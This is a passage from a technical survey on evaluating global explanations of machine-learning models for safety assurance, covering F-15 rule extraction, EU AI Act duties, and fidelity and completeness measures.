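The regulator who approves a model is only one of the people who may need an explanation of it. McDermid and colleagues set out what several kinds of reader need:

| Reader | Occasion | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approving the system | Global |
| Company that provides the system | Deciding whether to release it | Global |
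| Expert user, such as a clinician | Deciding whether to act on a prediction | Global for the model, local for the prediction |
| Person affected by the prediction | Receiving or challenging it | Local |
| Accident investigator | Finding out what went wrong | Both |

Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, assigns global explanations mainly to developers and recommends local ones for accident investigations. A local explanation might be enough to establish why the plant's network raised no alarm on the day of an explosion. But investigators also have to prevent the next accident, so they need to know which other dangerous states the network would fail to detect.

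McDermid and colleagues suggest that once a system is in use, local explanations of its critical predictions could help engineers keep the safety case up to date. If the predictions start to depend on something unexpected, the assumptions behind the approval may no longer hold. Global explanations also go out of date, and Jia and colleagues recommend generating new ones whenever the model changes.

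Regulators have relatively few methods for explaining a whole model, since most methods explain single predictions. For system approval, McDermid and colleagues suggest readable models, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) and influential training cases. Of these, only readable models describe a model's behaviour as a whole. Jia and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, classify the other two as local.

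### Rules from a flight-control network

Jia and colleagues preferred a feature ranking to a set of rules partly because doctors agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, often have written requirements with numerical limits and can compare a rule with those limits directly.

In the early 2000s, NASA and its partners developed a control system to help a damaged aircraft keep flying and tested it on a heavily modified F-15. The controller relied on stability and control derivatives, which describe how the forces on an aircraft change when, for example, its nose rises or a control surface moves. A network trained in advance supplied the standard values. A second network, called a dynamic cell structure, learned corrections during the flight so that the controller could adapt if something broke.

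The second network was difficult to assure because it could change after the engineers had tested it. In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, investigated whether extracted rules could help. Each unit of the network stores a point in the space of possible inputs, and the unit whose point is closest to a new input handles that input. The inputs that one unit handles form its cell. The network learns by moving a unit's point towards the inputs it handles:

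Δw = ε(v − w)

Here v is the input, w is the stored point and ε sets the size of the step. The network can also add units as it learns.

The extraction method turns each cell into one rule:

1. Train the network and record which unit handles each training input.
2. For each unit, collect its inputs and find the lowest and highest value of every variable.
3. Join these intervals with "and" to make the "if" part of the rule.
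4. Write the unit's category, or the intervals of its output values, as the "then" part.

One of the resulting rules applies when the speed is between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234 feet, and the aircraft's angles to the oncoming air are within narrow intervals. Under these conditions, the derivative that relates pitching to the angle of attack lies between 0.346 and 0.409. The data came from an F-15 simulator.

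Darrah and colleagues compared the rules with two project documents, which specified the software's requirements and interfaces. If a rule covers speeds or altitudes outside the permitted range, the network may have learned something it should not have. For example, if a developer starts the network with two units whose stored values are all zero, the cells could extend to an altitude of zero, far outside the conditions the system was designed for. An engineer would see this in the rules. Engineers could also check that the outputs change smoothly from one cell to the next. These were possible uses, and the researchers did not report finding such a fault in the flight networks.

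They tested how well the rules matched a network on a standard data set of 150 iris flowers from three species. They trained the network on 120 flowers, compared its answers with the rules' answers on the other 30, and repeated this until every flower had been in a test set. The rules and the network agreed on 82 percent of the flowers and differed on about 27 of the 150. They reported no such figure for the flight data, where the outputs are continuous and agreement is harder to define.

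Because the rules match the network imperfectly, comparing them with the requirements gives weaker evidence about the network. If a rule breaks a limit, the fault may be in the network or in the extraction. Even if every rule respects the limits, the network may still break one. The rules are boxes, but the cells have slanted sides, so the boxes can overlap or leave gaps. In the published flight rules, the first ends at Mach 0.7738 and the second begins just above Mach 0.7740. Neither applies at Mach 0.7739, although the network would still produce an output there.

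The aircraft's safety did not depend on the rules. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that in the test flights of summer 2003, the aircraft recorded the adaptive network's corrections but did not pass them to the controller. A separate safety monitor also checked the derivatives against stored values and would switch the system to a more basic mode if an error was too large or lasted too long.

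In the same project, a check of input ranges could have found all the permitted speeds and altitudes correct and still missed an error in the first network's output. The developers had trained that network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. They realised this only after flights in 1999, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. Williams found that, during the 2003 flights, the system's estimate of one derivative differed from the network's value by more than 50 percent.

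In 2005 a geometric version of the extraction method removed the mismatch between rules and network. Its rules agreed with one trained instance of the network 100 percent of the time. Exact agreement is possible because a cell has an exact mathematical description. An input x belongs to unit i if it is at least as close to that unit's point, w_i, as to the point w_j of every other unit, which means that

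2(w_j − w_i) · x ≤ |w_j|² − |w_i|² for every other unit j

Each of these conditions limits a weighted sum of all the variables, so the reader gets a limit on a mixture of altitude, speed and two angles rather than an interval for altitude. A single cell may need many such limits. Darrah and colleagues had already warned in 2004 that an exact description might be no easier to understand than the network's own weights, an early example of the conflict between fidelity and readability.

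Even a perfect set of rules describes the network only as it was when the rules were extracted. If the network keeps learning in flight, engineers have to extract the rules again to know whether it still meets the requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence that sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain products that already need independent safety checks (Annex I) and specific uses such as credit scoring (Annex III). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

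Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the main deadline for high-risk systems under Annex III by 16 months to 2 December 2027, with a further high-risk deadline in August 2028. The duties stayed largely the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time. Article 50 was not delayed and took effect on 2 August 2026, but it concerns telling people that they are dealing with AI, not explaining how a model works.

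Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, identify three sets of duties that involve explanations. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation on the system's design, logic and performance. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions that help users interpret the system's outputs and oversee it. Under Article 86, an organisation that uses an Annex III system to support decisions about people must give those affected "clear and meaningful explanations".

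The researchers, one of them a legal expert, translated these duties into properties of explanations:

| Property | Technical documentation | Instructions and oversight | Explanation to a person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that matter | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out no feature that matters | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | Required | To a reasonable degree | Not required |
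| Stays similar for similar inputs | Required | Required | Required |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | Required | Required | Partly required |
| Is short | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Is detailed | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Scope | Global | Both | Local |

The documentation duty is therefore the clearest legal requirement for a global explanation, and on this reading it requires fidelity, completeness and stability. In the table, however, stability means stability across similar inputs, not across retraining with a new seed.

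The properties are the researchers' interpretation, and they come without pass marks. Sovrano and colleagues leave the minimum level for each property to be settled. In the meantime, they offer a score for comparing methods. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, and for each legal duty they calculated a weighted average within each required group of properties:

w = Σ λ_s · Score(s) / Σ λ_s

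Here s is a property and λ_s is its legal weight, which is 1 if the property is mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. The final score is the plain average of the groups. A method scores zero if it has the wrong scope, for example if it is purely local and the duty requires a global explanation.

SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, ranked first for technical documentation, with a final score of 0.76. It scored 0.87 for faithfulness (13 out of 15, from ratings of 5, 5 and 3), 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for detail. RuleSHAP, a related method that produces rules, had a final score of 0.73, and averaged effect curves had 0.70.

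These numbers look more precise than they are. The researchers rated the methods from published literature, not by measuring them on a real system. They got initial ratings from ChatGPT and then changed every one. Raising RuleSHAP's stability rating by one point would put it ahead of SHAP. The researchers tested different legal weights and found that the rankings did not change, but these tests did not cover errors in the ratings. They state that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

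Unlike the AI Act, the F-15 documents gave numerical ranges that an engineer could compare with a rule. These ranges set limits on the network's behaviour but did not specify how closely the rules had to match the network, so nobody could say whether 82 percent agreement was enough.

### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has treated explainability as one of the building blocks of trustworthy AI since its first AI roadmap in 2020. It then worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, to study how neural networks could meet aviation safety standards. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a project that ran from July 2020 to May 2021. The project's main example was a system that detects other aircraft visually.

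The project built on "learning assurance", which consists of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Engineers must show, for instance, that the data represent the intended operating conditions and that the model still performs as well after they transfer it to the aircraft's hardware. One aim was to find out whether explanation methods could fill any gaps in these checks. The report also considers explanations as part of human-machine interaction. It discusses system-level and output-level methods separately, a division close to that between global and local explanations.

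EASA opened its first usable guidance on machine learning for consultation in April 2021. It set out objectives for systems that assist a human, in anticipation of formal rules planned for the next phase of EASA's roadmap. The project report has even less legal force, since Cima and colleagues state in a disclaimer that it is not binding advice and should create no expectations about future certification. A company could use the report to plan a safety case, but could not cite it as proof that its own explanations were good enough.

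## Accuracy as agreement with the model

An explanation of a network is accurate if it correctly describes what the network does, including its mistakes. The usual measure is fidelity, which compares the explanation's answers with the network's, whereas predictive accuracy compares them with the truth.

The chemical plant's temperature rule has a fidelity of 94 percent because it differs from the network only on six alarms, which the network raises and the rule does not. Five of those alarms were correct and one was false. The rule therefore loses five of the network's 95 correct answers and gains one, so its predictive accuracy is 91 percent.

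| | Agrees with the network | Agrees with the truth | Network's alarms it also raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 21 |
| The temperature rule | 94 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 15 of 21 |
| A rule that never shuts the plant down | 79 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 of 21 |

### When the two scores conflict

Zhou proves with one extra test case that raising one score can lower the other. Suppose that the network gets this case wrong and that engineers can change the rules' answer to it. Copying the network's answer lowers the rules' predictive accuracy, while giving the true answer lowers their fidelity. With such a case added as the plant's 101st, the temperature rule would have a fidelity of 94.1 percent and a predictive accuracy of 90.1 percent if it copied the mistake, or 93.1 and 91.1 percent if it gave the true answer.

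Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong. Everywhere else, agreeing with the network means being right, so a rule's two scores can differ by at most the network's error rate, which is 5 percent here. Adding a rule about low pressure and high flow would raise both scores. The conflict is sharper when the extracted rules are already more accurate than the network, as several researchers have found, because perfect fidelity would then reduce the rules' accuracy to the network's.

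Zhou concludes that the field had confused two goals. People who want an accurate, readable predictor, and use the network only as a tool for finding one, should measure predictive accuracy and ignore fidelity. People who want to understand the network itself should do the opposite. For them, rules that outperform the network are undesirable because they cannot show how it works. Safety assurance usually needs fidelity, because the network will control the plant and a rule that corrects its mistakes would hide them from the engineers looking for them.

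A surrogate's agreement with the model can differ widely from its accuracy on real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of the features, to imitate it. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On the real costs, the surrogate scored only 0.67 and the network 0.87. The surrogate therefore described the network fairly well but predicted costs worse than a linear model trained directly on them, which scored 0.78. Conversely, *PINE* (2026), a paper on simplifying large collections of decision trees, found that methods designed to preserve test accuracy could do so while their fidelity to the original collection varied substantially.

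### What to compare a score with

A rule that never shuts the plant down tells engineers nothing about the network, yet its fidelity is 79 percent, because the network is silent in 79 of the 100 cases. A fidelity score therefore needs a baseline. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, borrows one from weather forecasting:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

Here f is the model, g is the surrogate and r is a simple reference predictor. D is the average squared difference between two sets of outputs. A skill of 1 means that the surrogate matches the model exactly, 0 means that it does no better than the reference, and a negative skill means that it does worse. If an alarm counts as 1 and silence as 0, D is the share of cases in which two predictors disagree. The temperature rule agrees with the model in 94 percent of cases, but its skill compared with never shutting down is only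 1 − 0.06/0.21, or 0.71. Against a reference that always gives a 21 percent chance of an alarm, the skill is 0.64, so the reference has to be reported too.

Even a score with a baseline is an average. If the inputs fall into separate regions A_1, A_2 and so on, the overall disagreement is

D = Σ μ(A_k) · D_k

where μ(A_k) is the share of the test inputs in a region and D_k is the disagreement there. A region with few test inputs hardly affects the total. Burger tested this on surrogates that each described a model around one chosen point. On average they had a skill of 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the point they were supposed to explain. These were local explanations, but the arithmetic is the same for global ones. The temperature rule agrees with the network in all 79 quiet cases, all 15 high-temperature alarms and none of the six others. An engineer learns more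 from those three figures than from the 94 percent that combines them.

### Fidelity on different data

The same rule would score lower at a plant where pressure often dropped. Fidelity depends on both the explanation and the set of inputs, and the inputs can change after the explanation is finished.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measured the effect with records of about 31,000 bail defendants from two states, 19,000 school students from two districts and 22,000 patients from two counties. They built explanations of a neural network using data from one place and then measured fidelity in both. One of the programs they tested was MUSE, which summarises a whole model as a set of rules. They compared it with their own program, ROPE, which solves

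min over E of max over δ of L_δ(E, B)

where L_δ(E, B) is the disagreement between the explanation E and the model B after the data shift by δ. For each candidate explanation, ROPE looks for the small shift that does the most damage, and it keeps the candidate whose worst result is best. It approximates this search, because an exact solution would take too long.

| Explanation | Bail, original → new state | School, original → new district | Health, original → new county |
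|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE's explanation of the bail model disagreed with the model on one defendant in four in the original state and about two in five in the new one. Agreement fell much less for ROPE's single rule set, partly because it started lower, and in the new state it was only two percentage points higher than MUSE's. The version of ROPE with a separate rule set for each cluster of similar people did better in both states, but it gives the reader several rule sets instead of one.

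Fidelity can also stay the same while the model fails. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80 percent of the income range. A linear surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth, with a fidelity score of roughly 0.65 in both. But the network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle range to 0.93 in the richest tenth, where the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. An engineer monitoring only the fidelity score would not have noticed this. In the poorest tenth, the network's error barely rose, but fidelity fell to 0.29.

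### Fidelity for different groups of people

Average fidelity can also hide low fidelity for some groups of people. Balagopalan and colleagues measure this by subtracting the lowest fidelity for any group from the overall fidelity. Their largest gap came from local explanations, but global ones also did poorly. In one test, global surrogates explained a neural network that predicted whether law students of five racial groups would pass the bar exam. The gap was 13.5 points for a surrogate made of one curve per feature and 11.5 points for a decision tree. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest.

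These gaps can make an unfair model look fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap(E) − gap(B) = r_1 − r_0

where gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive answers, and r_1 and r_0 are the average values of E(x) − B(x) in each group. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and equal numbers of each apply. An explanation matches the model for every man but approves 15 of every 100 women whom the model refuses. It has a fidelity of 92.5 percent, and it shrinks the apparent gap from 20 points to 5.

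The remedies are unreliable. Balagopalan and colleagues repeated records from smaller groups until all groups were the same size, then trained new trees on the balanced data. This did not help for most data sets, and it made the gap considerably larger for one model of deaths in intensive care. Training a fairer network worked better on the bar exam data, where the average difference in the trees' fidelity between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the difference was still 7.0 points when fidelity was measured by AUC.

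### The same answers for different reasons

The explanations that misled the law students had high fidelity even though they left out the bail model's use of race. This can happen when an explanation uses features correlated with the ones it omits, and such an explanation can fail when the correlation no longer holds. Suppose a network shuts down a sealed vessel whenever the pressure is too high, and the extracted rule mentions only temperature, which rises and falls with the pressure. If the vessel leaked, it could get hot without the pressure rising. The rule would then predict a shutdown that the network wouldn't trigger.

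An explanation can also include a feature that the model may not use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so it can help predict the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin argues only that ProPublica's model could not show whether COMPAS uses race, and suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

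Engineers can separate the effects of correlated features by changing one while holding the other fixed. ROPE partly builds this into its search. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the explanation's average error under the worst permitted changes is at most ε, then a small change to any one feature shifts the explanation's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. They also tested ROPE on models that were themselves rule sets, so they could compare the explanation with the model's actual rules. When they built the explanations from data for a different state, ROPE's single rule set shared 6.2 rules with the bail model, compared with 4.4 for MUSE.

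Altered inputs may be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of census records and found that 73 percent of the results broke physical limits, such as by giving people negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between the features did not help. How a network responds to a negative capital gain matters little. A hot vessel with low pressure is also absent from the plant's records, but it can happen, so someone who knows the plant has to distinguish possible inputs from impossible ones.

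### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than rely on separate explanations with imperfect fidelity. If an explanation matched its model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a reader who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanation, or trust the model because of it. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

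This advice has a serious drawback if readable models are much less accurate. Rudin argues that they usually are not, at least for data with meaningful features such as age. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicts new arrests about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Rudin also argues more generally that limited data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. She presents this as a theory, and it does not guarantee a readable model for any particular task.

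The claim that explanations must be wrong has a mathematical counterpart in Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), which measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. An explanation that is less complex than its model must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two always agreed, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

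The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a large network is not necessarily complex in this sense. A network with a million weights might only compare the temperature with a limit, and a one-line rule could then describe it perfectly. Rudin would say that such a model was readable all along, but its owners would still need to extract the rule to know that. Complicated networks can also have exact explanations, such as the geometric rules for the F-15's network, which matched it completely but were hard to read. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a class of surrogates that must give the same answer as the original model on every input of interest.

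The 90 percent step also has a gap. Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the model on a case can see whether they agree, so the reader often knows when the explanation fails. This check does not help with cases nobody has run, which a global explanation is supposed to cover. The surrogate and the model may also reach the same answer in different ways.

Some philosophers object that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite two experiments. In one, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In the other, radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when they saw which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced a model. The radiologists saw local explanations, so that result is weak evidence for global ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*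 (2024) compares explanations to scientific models, which also simplify, and argues that they can give real understanding if people know where the explanations are inaccurate. It adds that readable models also only approximate the world.

The comparison with science supports Rudin as much as it supports her critics. Physicists who ignore friction generally know when it matters, whereas a fidelity of 94 percent does not identify the 6 percent of cases where the explanation disagrees with the model. A black box can be wrong about the world, as a readable model can, but its explanation can also be wrong. Rudin points out that engineers looking for faults therefore have to check two models instead of one. *No silver bullet* raises a different objection, that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that supposedly readable models, such as decision trees, also need explaining.

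Her argument is strongest against using an imperfect explanation to show that a model has no dangerous behaviour, since that behaviour may lie in the part the explanation gets wrong. It is much weaker against using one to look for faults. If an extracted rule suggests that a network treats asthma as protective, engineers can test the network directly on patients with and without asthma, so a mistaken rule wastes only some of their time.

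### Guarantees of fidelity

Standard statistics can put an upper limit on how often an explanation disagrees with the network. If the plant's 100 cases are a random sample of its states and nobody used them to choose the rule, an observed fidelity of 94 percent supports a true fidelity of at least about 88 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that fidelity is at least 99 percent, engineers would need 299 random cases with no disagreements. These tests compare the rule only with the network, so engineers do not need to know the true answers.

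Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, accept an explanation only if it has a guarantee of this type. Their surrogates are small machines that read a sequence of numbers, such as daily prices, and store a few of them for comparison. The program learns a surrogate from the network's outputs, tests it on fresh samples and revises it if it fails. The program also checks whether small changes to a sequence would reverse the surrogate's output. The guarantee of fidelity is statistical and covers only inputs drawn from a chosen reference distribution.

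*PINE* gives a similar guarantee for simplified collections of trees. It defines a region of typical inputs and removes trees only where this leaves every prediction in the region unchanged. The simplified collection will then give the same answer as the original on the next input with a probability that the user sets in advance. The method can remove more trees than methods that require agreement on all inputs, because it requires agreement only on typical ones. But the guarantee may weaken when the data shift, and a dangerous state at a chemical plant may well be untypical and so fall outside the region.

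Measured disagreement also limits how far a rule and a network can differ in predictive accuracy, since the difference cannot exceed the share of cases in which they disagree. For the plant, their accuracies differ by 4 percentage points and they disagree in 6% of cases. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops this idea into a guarantee. It measures how much two models disagree on unlabeled data and derives a limit on the gap between their true error rates that holds with a chosen probability. If engineers can prove that a simple surrogate is rarely wrong, they can extend a somewhat weaker guarantee to the network it imitates.

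All of these guarantees are about probabilities. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers proofs for every input in a region instead. Its explanations are circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is held at fixed values. A circuit passes if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where f_C(z) is the circuit's output, f_G(z) is the whole network's output, δ is the permitted difference and Z is a set of continuous regions, for example all inputs within a certain distance of some chosen examples. Because a circuit consists of the network's own parts, it is closer to the network's actual computation than an imitation built from outputs. It is not automatically readable, though, and the proof says nothing about inputs outside the regions that someone chose to check.

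## Completeness as coverage of the model's behaviour

An explanation can be accurate in what it covers and still omit something dangerous, as the chemical plant's temperature rule omits low pressure with high flow. The completeness criterion is meant to detect such omissions. However, researchers use the word "completeness" in at least six senses, and an explanation can be complete in one sense and far from complete in another.

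### An answer for every input

In work on extracted rules, a set of rules is complete if every input falls under at least one rule. The rules for the F-15's network were incomplete because of the gap between two of them.

Whether the temperature rule passes depends on how the engineers read it. The temperature is above the limit in 15 of their 100 test cases. If the rule means only "above the limit, the network shuts the plant down", it covers those 15 cases and makes no prediction for the other 85. If the engineers add "otherwise, the network does nothing", coverage rises to 100 percent, but they have learned nothing new about the network, and the added clause is wrong in six cases. Any set of rules can reach full coverage by adding a default clause like this one.

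### Every decision of one kind

Engineers who care most about shutdowns can ask what share of the network's alarms an explanation accounts for. The temperature rule accounts for 15 of 21, or 71 percent, although its fidelity is 94 percent. Fidelity is higher because it also counts the quiet cases. For a rule that raises no alarms of its own,

fidelity = 1 − p(1 − r)

where p is the share of cases in which the network raises an alarm and r is the share of those alarms that the rule reproduces. As alarms become rarer, fidelity approaches 100 percent whatever the rule leaves out. If the network raised its 21 alarms in 10,000 cases instead of 100, the same rule would have a fidelity of 99.94 percent and would still miss six of them.

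Dangerous events are usually rare, so a safety case should separately report the share of the network's alarms that the explanation accounts for. It should also check for false alarms, because a rule that always shuts the plant down accounts for all 21 alarms but adds 79 that the network never raised.

Completeness can also be measured by the share of alarm causes the rule describes, rather than the share of alarms it covers. The network has two triggers and the rule describes one, so by this measure the rule is half complete. A trigger that caused a single alarm would hardly change the percentage of alarms covered, but it could be the one the engineers most need to know about.

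### A usable result for every input

In computer security, attackers choose some of the inputs. If an explanation method fails on certain inputs, an attacker can exploit them. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, therefore call a method complete if it can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input. This is one of their six criteria:

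| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Removing the features with the highest scores quickly changes the network's output |
| Descriptive sparsity | Only a few features get high scores |
| Completeness | Every input gets a usable explanation |
| Stability | Repeated runs on one input give the same top features |
| Efficiency | Explanations arrive without delaying the analyst |
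| Robustness | An attacker cannot alter the input so that the explanation no longer fits the prediction |

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" treats accuracy and sparsity as general requirements, and completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness as especially relevant to security. In its tests, a method called LEMNA did badly on efficiency, taking about an hour to explain the largest Android app, which had some 530,000 features.

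They tested six methods, all of which explain single predictions. Three of these, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, treat the network as a black box and work by perturbation:

1. Make many copies of the input, each with some randomly chosen features set to zero.
2. Have the network classify every copy.
3. Fit a simple model to the network's answers and use its weights as the features' scores.

The last step works only if the network assigns copies to both classes. If it classifies nearly all of them as harmless, the simple model has no difference to explain, and the explanation is empty. This often happens with harmless apps, because deleting their features seldom makes them look malicious, whereas deleting features from malware tends to remove whatever made it look malicious. For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, while a method that calculates its scores directly from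 the network's weights identified the app's touchscreen, launcher and internet features as relevant.

Warnecke and colleagues found that a usable explanation could sometimes emerge when only 5 percent of the copies fell into the opposite class. They then counted how many inputs reached even that level:

| Network and task | Harmless inputs that reach 5% | Malicious or vulnerable inputs that reach 5% | All inputs that fall short |
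|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+, Android malware | 24.2% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| DAMD, Android malware from bytecode | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| Mimicus+, malicious PDFs | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| VulDeePecker, flaws in source code | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% |

On average, a third of the inputs did not meet the requirement. The three methods that use the network's weights do not have this problem. Warnecke and colleagues advise against using perturbation-based methods in security unless analysts can compensate for the incomplete explanations in some other way.

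The gaps would carry over to a global explanation built from these local ones. If an analyst averaged SHAP scores over all of Drebin+'s apps, many of the harmless apps would contribute blanks, so the resulting ranking of features would mostly reflect how the network recognises malware. It would show much less about what makes the network accept an app as harmless, which is what an attacker wants to know.

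### Contributions that add up

For methods that divide an output among the features, completeness is a matter of arithmetic. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define it as

Σ_j Φ_j(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where Φ_j(x) is the contribution of feature j to the output for input x, and E[f(X)] is the average output over some reference inputs. Suppose the plant's network gives today's conditions a danger score of 0.9, against an average of 0.2. Contributions of 0.5 from temperature, 0.1 from pressure and 0.1 from flow add up to the difference of 0.7, so they are complete. Contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 would be equally complete.

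Contributions can add up correctly and still mislead readers about how a model's output responds to a feature. For example, a network might use only temperature, with a score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. At the temperature where the score is exactly 0.5, completeness forces temperature's contribution to be zero, although one more degree would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result for SHAP and other methods that satisfy completeness and, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, explain each feature from its own function alone. For flexible models such as neural networks, inferences from these contributions alone about how the output responds to a change in a feature are not guaranteed to beat random guessing. The proof concerns the worst case over all such models, so the contributions may still be informative about a particular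 one. Changing the feature and running the model again tests the response more directly.

### Concepts that recover the model's performance

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether a list of concepts is enough to account for how well a network performs. They cut the network at an intermediate layer and replace the activity there with a few numbers that measure how strongly each concept is present. A small extra network tries to rebuild the original activity from these numbers, and the rest of the original network then gives its answer. The completeness score is

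η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

Here A_concepts is the best accuracy that anyone can get from the concepts alone, A_model is the accuracy of the intact model and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, all measured against the true labels of a validation set. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, chance is 50 percent and the concepts alone give 80 percent, then

η = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75

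In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues explained a network that classified film reviews with 90 percent accuracy. Four concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive, had a completeness score of 0.97, meaning that they preserved 97 percent of the network's advantage over guessing. If chance is 50 percent, the concepts alone were right about 89 percent of the time.

Leaving out one concept can reduce the completeness score to zero, as Yeh and colleagues show with a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. A two-concept example would be a network that raises an alarm when exactly one of two valves is open. If each valve is open half the time, independently of the other, knowing the state of both predicts the alarm perfectly, but each valve would look irrelevant if judged alone because its state doesn't help predict the alarm.

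The completeness score has a weakness as a measure of explanation, because it compares predictions made from the concepts with the correct answers, not with the model's predictions. If the model is right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and the concepts are right 80 percent of the time, the score is 0.75 regardless of how often the two agree. They agree on 90 percent of cases if the concepts fail wherever the model fails, plus another 10 percent of cases, but on only 70 percent if their mistakes never coincide.

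Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid this by measuring how closely the concepts can reproduce the model's own outputs. They call the smallest achievable error the model completeness error, and prove that

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the error in rebuilding the internal activity from the concepts. The fidelity error is the resulting error in the model's outputs, and L bounds how much the rest of the network can amplify the reconstruction error. Concepts that rebuild the activity exactly are therefore complete. On an image classifier, the actual fidelity errors were between about a tenth and a quarter of their upper limit. All three errors are averages over a chosen input distribution or data set, so the guarantee holds only there.

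The same paper distinguishes recovering the original network's outputs from making the concepts' contributions add up. A method can divide the rebuilt network's output among the concepts with no remainder even when that output differs from the original's, in which case the contributions fully account for the wrong model. An explanation that recovers the outputs can also be unreadable. A list of every unit in the layer would recover them perfectly, but readers would learn nothing from it.

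### Features that fix the output

A set of features can also be complete in the sense that it settles the model's answer. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set S a global sufficient reason if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for all inputs x and z

The left side is the model's output for a mixed input, which takes the features in S from x and all other features from z. If the output never changes when the other features are replaced, those features never affect it. Suppose the plant's network also receives the day of the week but ignores it. Temperature, pressure and flow together are then a global sufficient reason. Temperature alone is not, because at normal temperature the output still depends on pressure and flow.

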